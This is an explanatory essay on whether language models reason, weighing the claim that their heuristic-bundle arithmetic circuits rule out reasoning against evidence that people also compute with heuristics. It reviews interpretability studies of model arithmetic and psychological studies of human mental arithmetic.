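# Human heuristics and the double standard in denying reasoning to language models

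## The two arguments and the terms they use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many questions that people answer by reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether the models reason too. Some say a model isn't reasoning if its answers come from a large stock of learned rules of thumb rather than from one general procedure. Others reply that people also rely on rules of thumb, and nobody concludes from this that people don't reason. If the reply is right, the first group is holding models to a standard that people would also fail.

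Two arithmetic examples show what the parties mean. Given the text "226 − 68 =", a language model can immediately continue with 158. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models do such sums internally. It found many separate rules, each of which makes certain answers a little more likely (answers between 150 and 180, for instance), rather than the column method that children learn at school. Adults reject "6 × 4 = 23" faster than "6 × 4 = 22", according to earlier experiments that *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* (Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues, 2024) reviews. They can reject 23 without calculating 24, because the product has to be even. Most people who do this kind of checking task report that they don't calculate the answer.

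### Heuristics, algorithms and tables

A heuristic is a rule that uses only some of the relevant information and gives a useful answer or partial answer in many cases, but isn't guaranteed to be right. The odd-or-even check is a heuristic for judging whether a multiplication is correct. It accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, such as 22.

An algorithm is a fixed step-by-step procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. Column subtraction, for example, goes from the rightmost digit to the left, borrowing where necessary, and works for whole numbers of any length. Computer scientists often use heuristics when they have no algorithm, or none that is fast enough. *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of integer programming, the search for the whole numbers that best satisfy a set of constraints, where the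 current belief is that no efficient algorithm solves every case. Subtraction, by contrast, has a fast, exact algorithm that schoolchildren know, so it is a little surprising to find a model relying on heuristics for it.

A lookup table stores each question with its answer and computes nothing. A table for subtracting whole numbers between 0 and 1,000, leaving out negative answers, would need 501,501 entries and could not answer 1,001 − 1. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed "Blockhead", that passes for intelligent by using a gigantic table. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), the most dismissive view of language models is that they are real-world approximations of Blockhead.

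A heuristic bundle is a set of heuristics whose outputs combine to produce one answer. Researchers usually call this a "bag of heuristics". For example, two rules together can solve 226 − 68. One rounds both numbers to the nearest ten, giving 230 − 70, so the answer is near 160. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 8, to work out that the answer ends in 8. Neither rule is enough alone, but the number nearest to 160 that ends in 8 is 158, which is correct. The same rules fail on 223 − 66. Rounding gives 220 − 70, or about 150, and the last digit must be 7. The nearest number to 150 that ends in 7 is 147, but the right answer is 157. More rules would fix this case, and a very large number of them might fix nearly every case, but they still wouldn't guarantee a correct answer. The rules inside real models are different from these two and far more numerous. Nikankin and colleagues place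 the bundle they found somewhere between an algorithm and plain memorization.

The line between a bundle and an algorithm is less clear than these definitions suggest. Column subtraction is a collection of small rules, such as what to do with a 6 over an 8, and each rule ignores most of the digits. *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post that defends a heuristics-only picture of neural networks, concedes that basically anything can be broken down into heuristics if the bag can be any size. So finding small local rules inside a system can't by itself show that the system lacks an algorithm. That depends on whether the rules together follow a fixed procedure that is guaranteed to be right for every input of the stated kind.

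### Models and their ways of answering

A language model is a large network of simple computing units that developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. A neuron is one of these units. It takes in numbers from earlier parts of the network and outputs a number that is high for some inputs and low for others.

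A direct answer is one that a model gives without writing intermediate steps. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and math problems if the prompt included worked examples, or just the instruction to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought by default. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some outputs so that the model produces them more often. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes one version, suited to mathematics and programming, in which a program checks the model's work and the reward depends on the result.

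The name "reasoning model" doesn't settle whether such a model reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) revives computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that programmers assume what they ought to show when they call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND".

### The denial argument

Written out as premises, the case against the models is short.

- D1: On this task, the model's answers come from a heuristic bundle.
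- D2: Answering from a heuristic bundle is not reasoning.
- So the model does not reason on this task.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the premises are different kinds of claim. D1 is about what goes on inside a particular network, and researchers can test it by switching off neurons and seeing which answers change. D2 is about what counts as reasoning, which no experiment on a model could establish. Nikankin and colleagues, whose work is usually cited to support D1, don't assert D2. They describe arithmetic as a reasoning task that the models solve in an unexpected way.

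D2 comes from other people. In *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’* (2025), an essay for the Wall Street Journal, the journalist Christopher Mims wrote that AI models simulate intelligence by learning "an enormous number of rules of thumb", whereas people and even animals build models of how the world works. Højer (2025) makes a similar, more academic argument in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, but refers to statistical regularities instead of heuristics. Højer argues that definitions of reasoning tend to require logical, systematic thinking, and that training a network to predict text does not enforce logical consistency. At most, the network picks up regularities that resemble it, so models are "statistical pattern matchers" and not "genuine reasoners". This gives D2 a rationale, because if reasoning has to be systematic, a collection of rules that usually gives the right answer doesn't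 qualify.

### The parity argument

The reply targets D2 by way of people.

- P1: People's answers often come from heuristic bundles.
- P2: People are reasoning when they answer in this way.
- So D2 is false.

D2 is a universal claim, so one counterexample would refute it. According to the parity argument, ordinary human thinking contains very many counterexamples.

P1 is at least somewhat plausible, given how little people can hold in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reviews estimates that put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items, or perhaps only four. It also repeats the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of someone checking whether just 140 independent beliefs are all consistent. An exhaustive check would cover about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations and take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. People can't be running procedures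 like that, so they must be using methods that need less computation. This doesn't establish P1, though, because such a method could be a single heuristic, a memory, or a modest algorithm. Psychologists would have to determine task by task whether people use a bundle of heuristics.

Common usage supports P2. Højer quotes a survey by Huang and Chang that separates formal reasoning, which follows rules, from informal reasoning, which "relies on intuition, experience, and common sense". On that definition, much heuristic thinking counts as reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) assumes the same when it lists errors from human-like mental shortcuts among failures of reasoning, since a shortcut must be reasoning to be bad reasoning. But usage is weak evidence here, because Højer cites the same survey to show how unclear the word "reasoning" has become.

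*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) comes close to stating the whole parity argument. It reports that models' choices between risky options shift with the wording of the scenario, much as people's do according to prospect theory, a leading psychological account of such choices. It concludes that people typically decide by heuristics and that the models have picked up the same heuristics along with human language. But the similarity is in the choices, and two systems can make the same mistakes by different means. Both D1 and P1 are about the means.

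If the parity argument works, it removes one reason for denying that models reason, but it doesn't show that they do, even though its users sometimes want it to. Showing that requires a further argument. Kempt and Lavie offer one based on the ability of reasoning models to test and revise their own intermediate steps, though they grant that the result is brittle and lacks common sense.

### Three ways to keep the denial

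Someone who still wants to deny reasoning to models can reject P1 by saying that the human bundle and the model's bundle are different sorts of thing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) makes part of this case in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She allows that people "probably" use a mix of heuristics and abstract models of the world, but doubts that they could learn nearly as many specific rules as a big network can. She guesses that limits on memory, speed and energy force people to form general ideas. This is a reasonable guess, but a difference in the number of rules is not yet a difference between reasoning and something else. One would still have to explain why a small bundle plus some abstraction counts as reasoning and a huge bundle doesn't.

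Rejecting P2 sets a stricter standard for reasoning. By that standard, the adult who dismisses 23 in a fraction of a second isn't reasoning either, though she can reason and didn't need to at that moment. There is no double standard in this position, since the person and the model get the same verdict for the same performance. But it implies that a lot of what people call reasoning isn't reasoning. It also makes "the model did not reason" a weak criticism, since that would put the model's subtraction on a level with a competent adult's quick check.

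The remaining option is to amend D2 so that answering from a heuristic bundle is not reasoning unless the system also meets a further condition, one that people meet and models do not. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) suggests a check on the consistency of one's own reasoning. People fall for fallacies too, it says, but they can learn to recognise them, whereas models lack such a check. It cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt explicitly asked for criticism. Those models are now old, and a system that spots a fallacy when told to look for one is not obviously worse off than a student who spots it after a logic course. Still, this option is probably the most promising of the three, because it replaces a dispute about a word with a question that one can investigate. The danger is that the condition will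 be chosen to fit the verdict. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the habit of treating any departure from the human way of solving a problem as proof that the model has no real competence. They do not accept every mechanism, however. A giant table of memorized sums would fail their test because it is useless on new cases, a failure that would also count against a person.

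### On this task, in this mode, or ever

"The model does not reason" can mean that it does not reason on this task, that it does not reason in this mode (when giving direct answers, say), or that it never reasons. The denial argument supports only a verdict on one task in one mode. Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic problems with two numbers, in models that had to produce the result as the next token, so their evidence does not apply to a model that writes out the subtraction digit by digit.

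Whether it is true that a model "doesn't do arithmetic by an algorithm" can depend on whether it has to answer immediately or can reason step by step. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem but solve it when allowed a longer chain of thought. They compare this to a student who can't do a problem in her head but does it immediately with pen and paper. Antikythera's *Generality* similarly describes a single model that relies on learned heuristics when it has to respond immediately and behaves quite differently when it can work through a train of thought.

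People often switch between these meanings. Mims, for example, starts from studies of arithmetic and route-finding. In the route-finding study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on millions of turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan. It gave usable directions with 99% accuracy, but its performance fell sharply when they closed 1% of the streets. These findings are about particular tasks, and the Manhattan network was not even a general chatbot, yet the essay's headline is that AI is "barely thinking at all". Beckmann and Queloz have the better policy of asking which mechanism handles a given task in a given model, instead of where language models as a class belong.

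The slide also happens in the other direction. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about the company's AI proof in the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he said that the model reasons as a human would. Even if he is right about the proof, it doesn't follow that the same model is reasoning when it completes "226 − 68 =". Likewise, finding that a model subtracts with a bundle of heuristics doesn't show how it produced the proof. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, extends the denial to long chains of thought, which he regards as an aid to "approximate retrieval" from the training data. That is a separate hypothesis and needs its own evidence in place of D1.

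P2 needs the same care, because it is easily confused with the uncontroversial claim that a healthy adult is a reasoner. P2 is the stronger claim that the adult is reasoning *while* a heuristic bundle supplies the answer. A fair comparison therefore has to match the adult's quick rejection of 23 to the model's direct answer, and the adult's work with a pencil to the model's chain of thought.

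## What a heuristic bundle is inside a language model

Most of the evidence for D1, the premise that a model's answers on a task come from a heuristic bundle, is about arithmetic. It goes back to October 2024, when Nikankin and colleagues looked inside Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J as these models added, subtracted, multiplied and divided whole numbers from 0 to 300. (The "B" in a name stands for billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-J has about six billion.)

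### Finding the part of the network that does the sum

These networks are stacks of layers, 32 of them in Llama3-8B. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which process the information at each token separately. At the last token of the problem, the equals sign, the network produces a score for every possible next token. The highest-scoring token is the model's answer.

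The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the output of every component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's output with the recording. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the first problem's answer, 38, more likely, the component mattered for the calculation. Repeating this for each component over many problems identifies a circuit, the subset of the network that carries out a task.

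In the circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the equals sign. In Llama3-8B, six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. The neuron banks in roughly the second half of the network then produce the answer.

To check that they had found the right parts, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average over all the arithmetic problems, which removes whatever those parts contribute about the particular problem. They then measured how high the correct answer still scored compared with the top-scoring token. On a scale where 0 is a network with every component averaged out and 1 is the intact network, the circuit reached 0.96. This figure, called faithfulness, means that the rest of the network adds little on these problems. Because it is based on scores, it isn't the percentage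 of problems the circuit got right.

Cutting the circuit much further, to about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers, still kept faithfulness high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

### What the neurons respond to

An active neuron in one of these banks raises the scores of certain tokens. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots showed clean bands or grids. The rule that favours answers between 150 and 180 comes from a neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that is active for subtractions with results in that range. Another neuron raises the score of 0 when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal. A third responds when a number in an addition leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Neurons like this third one often supply information to later layers instead of favouring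 an answer directly.

The researchers drew up a list of rule types from what they saw: ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division only, small sets of unrelated results. A program then compared every important neuron with every rule. It counted a match if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped by at least 60% with the problems the rule picks out. By this test, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one type of heuristic.

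A match like this shows only that a neuron's activity follows a pattern, and the model might not use the pattern. To find out, the researchers ablated (switched off) all the neurons of one heuristic type and tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on the second generally fell less. The drop was only partial because several other types of rule still contributed to the right answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every problem they should.

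In a second experiment, the researchers identified which types of heuristic should apply to each problem and switched off neurons from all of those types together. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from types that didn't apply. It is the study's strongest evidence for D1, because the researchers could predict which neurons a sum would depend on from its numbers and result alone.

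The bundle also doesn't seem to be left over from an earlier, tidier method. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different points in its training. In all the copies that could do arithmetic reasonably well, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

### 226 − 68 by hand

A simplified version of the running example shows how rules like these can produce an exact answer. The first rule below is the real neuron from layer 24. The other two are invented, but are of types that the researchers found.

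The range rule limits the answer to the 31 numbers from 150 to 180. The last-digit rule, which requires an 8 at the end, leaves only 158, 168 and 178. A narrower range rule, covering 150 to 165, then leaves only 158. No single rule performs the whole subtraction. Even the range rules require only a rough idea of how big the two numbers are, not their exact difference.

Real neurons, however, add varying amounts to candidates' scores rather than crossing candidates out. Suppose each rule adds one point to every number it allows. In a second case, the narrow range rule responds at only a tenth of its normal strength.

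| Candidate | Range 150–180 | Ends in 8 | Range 150–165 | Total | Total with a weak third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

In the last column, 158 still scores highest, but a small contribution from an unrelated neuron could now change the answer to 168. All three rules are present and favor the right number, but one of them is too weak.

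The real bundle seems to fail this way too. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, whereas they should have had fewer if the failures came from gaps in the bundle. But those neurons added less in total to the correct answer's score. The difference was slight, so this explanation is promising but not settled.

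The older models failed much more often. Llama3-8B solved 95% of the problems overall and 96% of the subtractions, but Pythia solved only 4% of the subtractions and GPT-J 9%. The researchers looked for circuits using only problems that a model got right, so their account of subtraction in Pythia and GPT-J is based on the small share of subtractions those models solved.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

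Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different method. Their paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), describes how the model adds 36 and 59. They built a second network that imitates the model but replaces its neurons with "features", units that are more likely than neurons to respond to one recognisable thing. They could then trace which features influence which others, and test the results by changing features in the original model.

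The sum runs along two paths at once. One is approximate. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn drives one for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. It picks up that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in an addition table turns this into a sum that ends in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95. (Asked how it got there, Claude described carrying the 1.)

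The feature for 6 + 9 is active outside ordinary written sums too, such as in a table of astronomical measurements where the model has to predict the minute at which an observation ends. It also helps with academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the model can get the publication year by adding 36 and 59. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This part of the bundle is therefore a small piece of general-purpose arithmetic, not just a memory of particular sums.

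Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Their graphs also describe the imitation network directly and Claude only indirectly. The example is good evidence that this mechanism exists, but it can't show how often Claude adds this way.

### Addition as turning a dial

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B) but reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They argued that the models add using a single method, which they call the Clock algorithm.

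On this account, the network stores a number as positions on several dials plus a position along a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, which is the paper's name for the whole shape. The dials have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the dial with period 10 returns to its starting point every ten numbers. Each unit on that dial is a turn of 36 degrees, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees is the position for 5. Each unit on the dial with period 100 is 3.6 degrees, so 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4. These add up to 342 degrees, the position for 95.

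In principle, the dial with period 100 could give every sum below 100 on its own. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error in the angle gives a wrong answer. The faster dials make up for this by separating neighbours clearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested what would happen if GPT-J stored numbers only along a line. The line fitted the stored numbers almost perfectly, but adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

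They have good evidence for much of this. When they replaced GPT-J's internal state for a number with the state their formula predicts, the model could still add with it. They also found that the model works in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last token, the neuron banks in layers 14 to 18 build the dials for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer.

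The step that is missing is the central one. To add two angles stored as sines and cosines, a network could use the school identity

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

and the paper suggests that it does something like this. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation in the model. They allow that the Clock might be one method among several, and their fit was weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the two older models.

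When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Failure to carry doesn't seem to explain the low answers, because the last digits were no more likely than otherwise to add up to more than 10 in those cases. The researchers suspect the stage that turns the dials into an answer. Numbers that are 10 apart have the same position on the dials with periods 2, 5 and 10, so they differ only on the slow dial and the line. This is much the same weakness as in the table above, where 168 came close to beating 158. So a mechanism that one paper calls an algorithm fails as one would expect from a combination of partial constraints of unequal strength.

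### When a bundle is an algorithm

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, an April 2026 paper, still describes the field as split between heuristic accounts of arithmetic and more structured ones. Part of this split may only be a difference in description. Researchers could call a neuron that is active whenever a sum is even either a heuristic for even results or one part of a dial with period 2.

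The two descriptions can both be true, because partial constraints are sometimes enough to guarantee an answer. In a two-path procedure like Claude's, one path finds the exact last digit and the other estimates the answer. The procedure then picks the number with that last digit closest to the estimate. Numbers that share a last digit are at least 10 apart, so the procedure is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. Claude's estimate of 92 for 36 + 59 was off by 3, so the procedure gave the right answer. Rounding 223 − 66 to 150 is off by 7, which is why the two-rule method failed on that problem earlier. If the estimate is always off by less than 5 for some stated kind of input, the procedure is always right on those inputs and is an algorithm by the definition used here. If the estimate is sometimes off by more, the procedure is only a heuristic bundle. Which one Claude has depends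 on how precise its paths are, and a single traced sum isn't enough to determine that.

The remainder of a sum depends only on the remainders of the numbers added, so a network can work out whether a sum is even, and its remainder when divided by 5, without knowing the sum. Together these two facts determine the last digit. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8. This is a case of the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, a number's remainders determine it up to multiples of the divisors' product.

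*Convergent Evolution* (2026) offers evidence that training can lead networks towards this structure. It examined models trained on addition in different number bases. The model trained in base 10 learned remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and the one trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15. The paper found no such structure in base 16, which isn't the product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

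The clearest case of an orderly bundle so far is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition machinery and then converts 14 into February, rather than adding directly on a 12-month cycle. When the researchers copied the internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February.

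Most of the addition step traces to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons instead only reduced it to 86%. Two of the 28 handle parity, and without them the model's preferences shifted towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

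Dials with these periods give the same reading for 14 and 114, since both leave the same remainder when divided by 100. When the researchers copied states in the other direction, from questions about months into plain additions, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

This looks much more like an algorithm than a pile of unrelated rules does. The parts have distinct roles, the same few neurons serve numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and 28 neurons are far too few to hold a table of 10,000 sums. It still doesn't meet the definition, because the model gets some sums wrong. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods, because the drop from 95% to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers. They studied only one model and only addition, so their result doesn't replace the bundle account of multiplication or division.

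The following month, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) reported a bundle that clearly isn't an algorithm in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. They asked models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. An exact method is to add the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers to the difference between the logarithms of the two units, then check the sign of the total. For this pair, the number part is about +1.96 and the unit part is −2, so the total is about −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly longer.

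A cruder rule fitted the models' preferences better. For close comparisons of metric lengths like this one, the researchers tried to predict how strongly one Qwen3 model preferred one answer over the other. Knowing only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76% of the variation, while the exact sizes of those two differences explained 6%. Errors were concentrated where the two cues favored opposite answers and nearly cancelled out.

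Here the same two cues form an algorithm if the system adds them precisely, but only a heuristic bundle if it keeps little more than their direction. Sasaki and colleagues therefore define a heuristic as a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. By that definition, a correct last-digit rule is also a heuristic, even when it is part of a procedure that never fails.

So someone who defends D2 by arguing that reasoning needs a reliable general procedure has to show, in addition to D1, that the rules together don't guarantee the answer. There is good evidence of this for comparing lengths. The case is less clear for small additions in the Llama models, where the strongest reason not to call the mechanism an algorithm is probably its narrow range. The column method works for numbers of any length, but estimating to within 5 gets harder as the numbers grow, and nobody has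 shown that these dials work for numbers with many digits.

### The same sum in words or code

If the heuristics respond to numerical facts, they should work whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in July 2026, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, with three Llama-3 models of one, three and eight billion parameters. They found the important neurons separately for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, then kept those common to all three.

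For addition and subtraction in the largest model, keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons in each later layer preserved nearly all of the correct answer's score. The earlier layers and the attention heads stayed intact. Switching off the shared neurons greatly reduced performance, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of a different one. They may be right, but the successful run used the same two numbers, so the copied activity may simply have included the finished answer. The test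 shows that these neurons carry the answer in all the forms, but not that they compute it in the same way.

The labels were less stable across the three forms than the neurons were. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons got exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three. The figure was 53.9% for addition and much lower for the other operations. Partial overlap was considerably higher, and well above chance. So a neuron that tracks a range of results in symbolic sums might also match a digit pattern in word problems, and it is hard to say which label describes what it does.

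A larger study from September 2026 had less favourable results. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on arithmetic with the numbers written as digits or spelled out, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. The circuits for digits and for English words overlapped little, scoring 0.145 on a scale where 1 means identical sets of neurons.

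These results don't necessarily conflict, because Naganna and colleagues looked for shared neurons using only problems that the models had solved, whereas de Varda and colleagues included the failures. De Varda and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to solve a problem in words when it engaged the circuit it used for digits, and that it almost never succeeded otherwise. The models may have a fairly general way of adding but often fail to use it when the numbers look unfamiliar. De Varda and colleagues note that shared neurons don't reveal which procedure those neurons carry out. Still, a model that can add 44 and 22 but not "forty-four" and "twenty-two" has a less general ability than its scores on ordinary sums suggest.

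### Newer models and separate digits

Nearly all the detailed work on heuristic neurons concerns models from 2024 or earlier with at most a few billion parameters, with Llama3-70B as the main exception. These models are also unusual in handling multi-digit numbers as single tokens. Llama3 does this for every whole number up to 1,000, so it has to produce 158 in one step. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the methods people learn at school depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that a model that reads and writes single digits might work differently.

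Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found in *Beyond the Readout* (October 2026) that Gemma4-12B holds a complete two-digit answer before it writes the first digit, even though it writes numbers one digit at a time. Part of its internal state has little effect on the digit it is about to write and a large effect on the next one. When the model was about to write 52, the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part for 57. The model still began with 5, and in 77.6% of such cases it then wrote the second digit of the substituted number. A second model, Ministral-3-14B, showed the same pattern.

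So even a model that writes digit by digit doesn't seem to add column by column as it writes. How it gets the complete answer is still unclear. The dials explain less in Gemma than in Llama. The directions in Gemma's internal state that best match them recovered only 23% of the effect that the researchers could produce by swapping answers, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. It would therefore be risky to assume that a current model adds in the way the Llama studies describe. Juan and colleagues also switched off Gemma's thinking mode, so their study, like the earlier ones, covers only direct answers.

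The count of heuristics also depends on human judgement. Nikankin and colleagues could test only for rules they had thought of, and they chose the 60% threshold by judging how many false matches it let through. A neuron can match several rules at once, and about 9% of the important neurons matched none. Those neurons might follow no rule, or rules that people don't find natural. The ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter, but describing them as a set of separate, recognisable rules of thumb depends partly on which rules the researchers could recognise.

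## How people do mental arithmetic, and how far models resemble them

P1, the premise that people's answers often come from heuristic bundles, is easiest to test on arithmetic, because psychologists have been timing people on small sums since at least the early 1970s. They can't ablate chosen neurons in people, so they rely on less direct evidence such as response times, errors and what people say they did. After half a century, this evidence still hasn't settled whether adults remember the answer to 2 + 3 or calculate it.

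### Recall, counting and decomposition

In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017) describe three ways of adding 5 and 7. A person can recall that the answer is 12, count on seven times from 5, or break the sum into easier ones, such as 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. Psychologists call the last method decomposition or transformation. It includes rounding and then correcting, so for 48 + 25 one can add 50 and 25 to get 75 and then subtract 2 (example from Neth and Payne, 2025, *Decade effects in mental addition*).

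As described, none of these three methods is a heuristic bundle. Counting on is an algorithm, though a slow one for large numbers. Decomposition is also an algorithm, because the correction makes it exact, whereas rounding alone would be a heuristic. Recall looks more like a lookup table. If people used only these three methods, and used them as described, P1 would be false of arithmetic. The case for P1 therefore depends on how recall really works and on what people do when they only have to judge an answer.

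Adults say they mostly recall the answers to simple sums. In 1996 LeFevre and colleagues asked 16 adults to solve the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers and report their method each time. They reported recall for about 71% of the sums. *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013) puts this share above 80% for small sums but at only 47% for those with answers above 10, excluding "ties" such as 8 + 8, which people find unusually easy.

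Ayala-Cuesta, Castro and Macizo (2025), in *Give or Take*, got similar figures from 50 adults in Granada, who reported recall for 63% of additions, counting for 24% and transformation for 10%. The sums were harder, though, such as 61 + 5, and participants only had to choose between two answers that were 2 or 4 apart, so the last digit was always enough to tell them apart. Few people can have memorized 61 + 5 as a separate fact, so "recall" probably often meant recalling 1 + 5 = 6 and leaving the 60 alone.

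People recall answers less often when a problem involves carrying. In a multiplication experiment with harder problems, *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* found that people reported recalling the answer to 24–45% of problems without a carry, depending on the type of problem, but only 6–13% of problems with one.

People also organize their steps around round numbers. Neth and Payne had 21 students add lists of single digits in their heads and timed each addition to the running total. Adding to a round total, as in 10 + 5, took 638 milliseconds on average. Reaching a round total, as in 15 + 5, took 823 milliseconds, stopping short of one, as in 15 + 4, took 935, and going past one, as in 15 + 6, took 1,298. Sums like 15 + 5 were quicker than sums like 15 + 4, even though larger numbers usually take longer to add. Students got 23% of lists wrong when no step reached a round total,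 and 5% when two steps did.

In a second experiment, the students saw two digits at a time and could add them in any order. With a running total of 15, they were almost as fast when the screen showed 4 and then 5 as when it showed 5 and then 4, so they must often have added the 5 first to make 20. They were no faster when it took both digits to reach a round number, as in 15 + 2 + 3. Neth and Payne suggest that people seek out round numbers mainly because doing so makes the next step so easy. Choosing the order this way requires noticing that a digit will make a round number and rearranging the problem to use it, which a stock of memorized sums could not do.

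### Do adults recall 2 + 3 or count it?

People take longer and make more mistakes as the numbers in a sum get larger, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. In 1972 Groen and Parkman gave first graders sums no larger than 5 + 4 and found that the smaller of the two numbers was the best predictor of how long a child took. Each extra unit in the smaller number added about 410 milliseconds. We would expect this if the children started from the larger number and counted on by the smaller, so that 2 + 4 becomes "4, 5, 6".

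For adults, the increase was only 20 milliseconds per unit, which Groen and Parkman thought too fast for counting. They concluded that adults nearly always recall the answer and count only when recall fails, on about 5% of trials. Counting on 5% of trials at a child's pace of 410 milliseconds per unit would add an average of 0.05 × 410, or about 20 milliseconds per unit.

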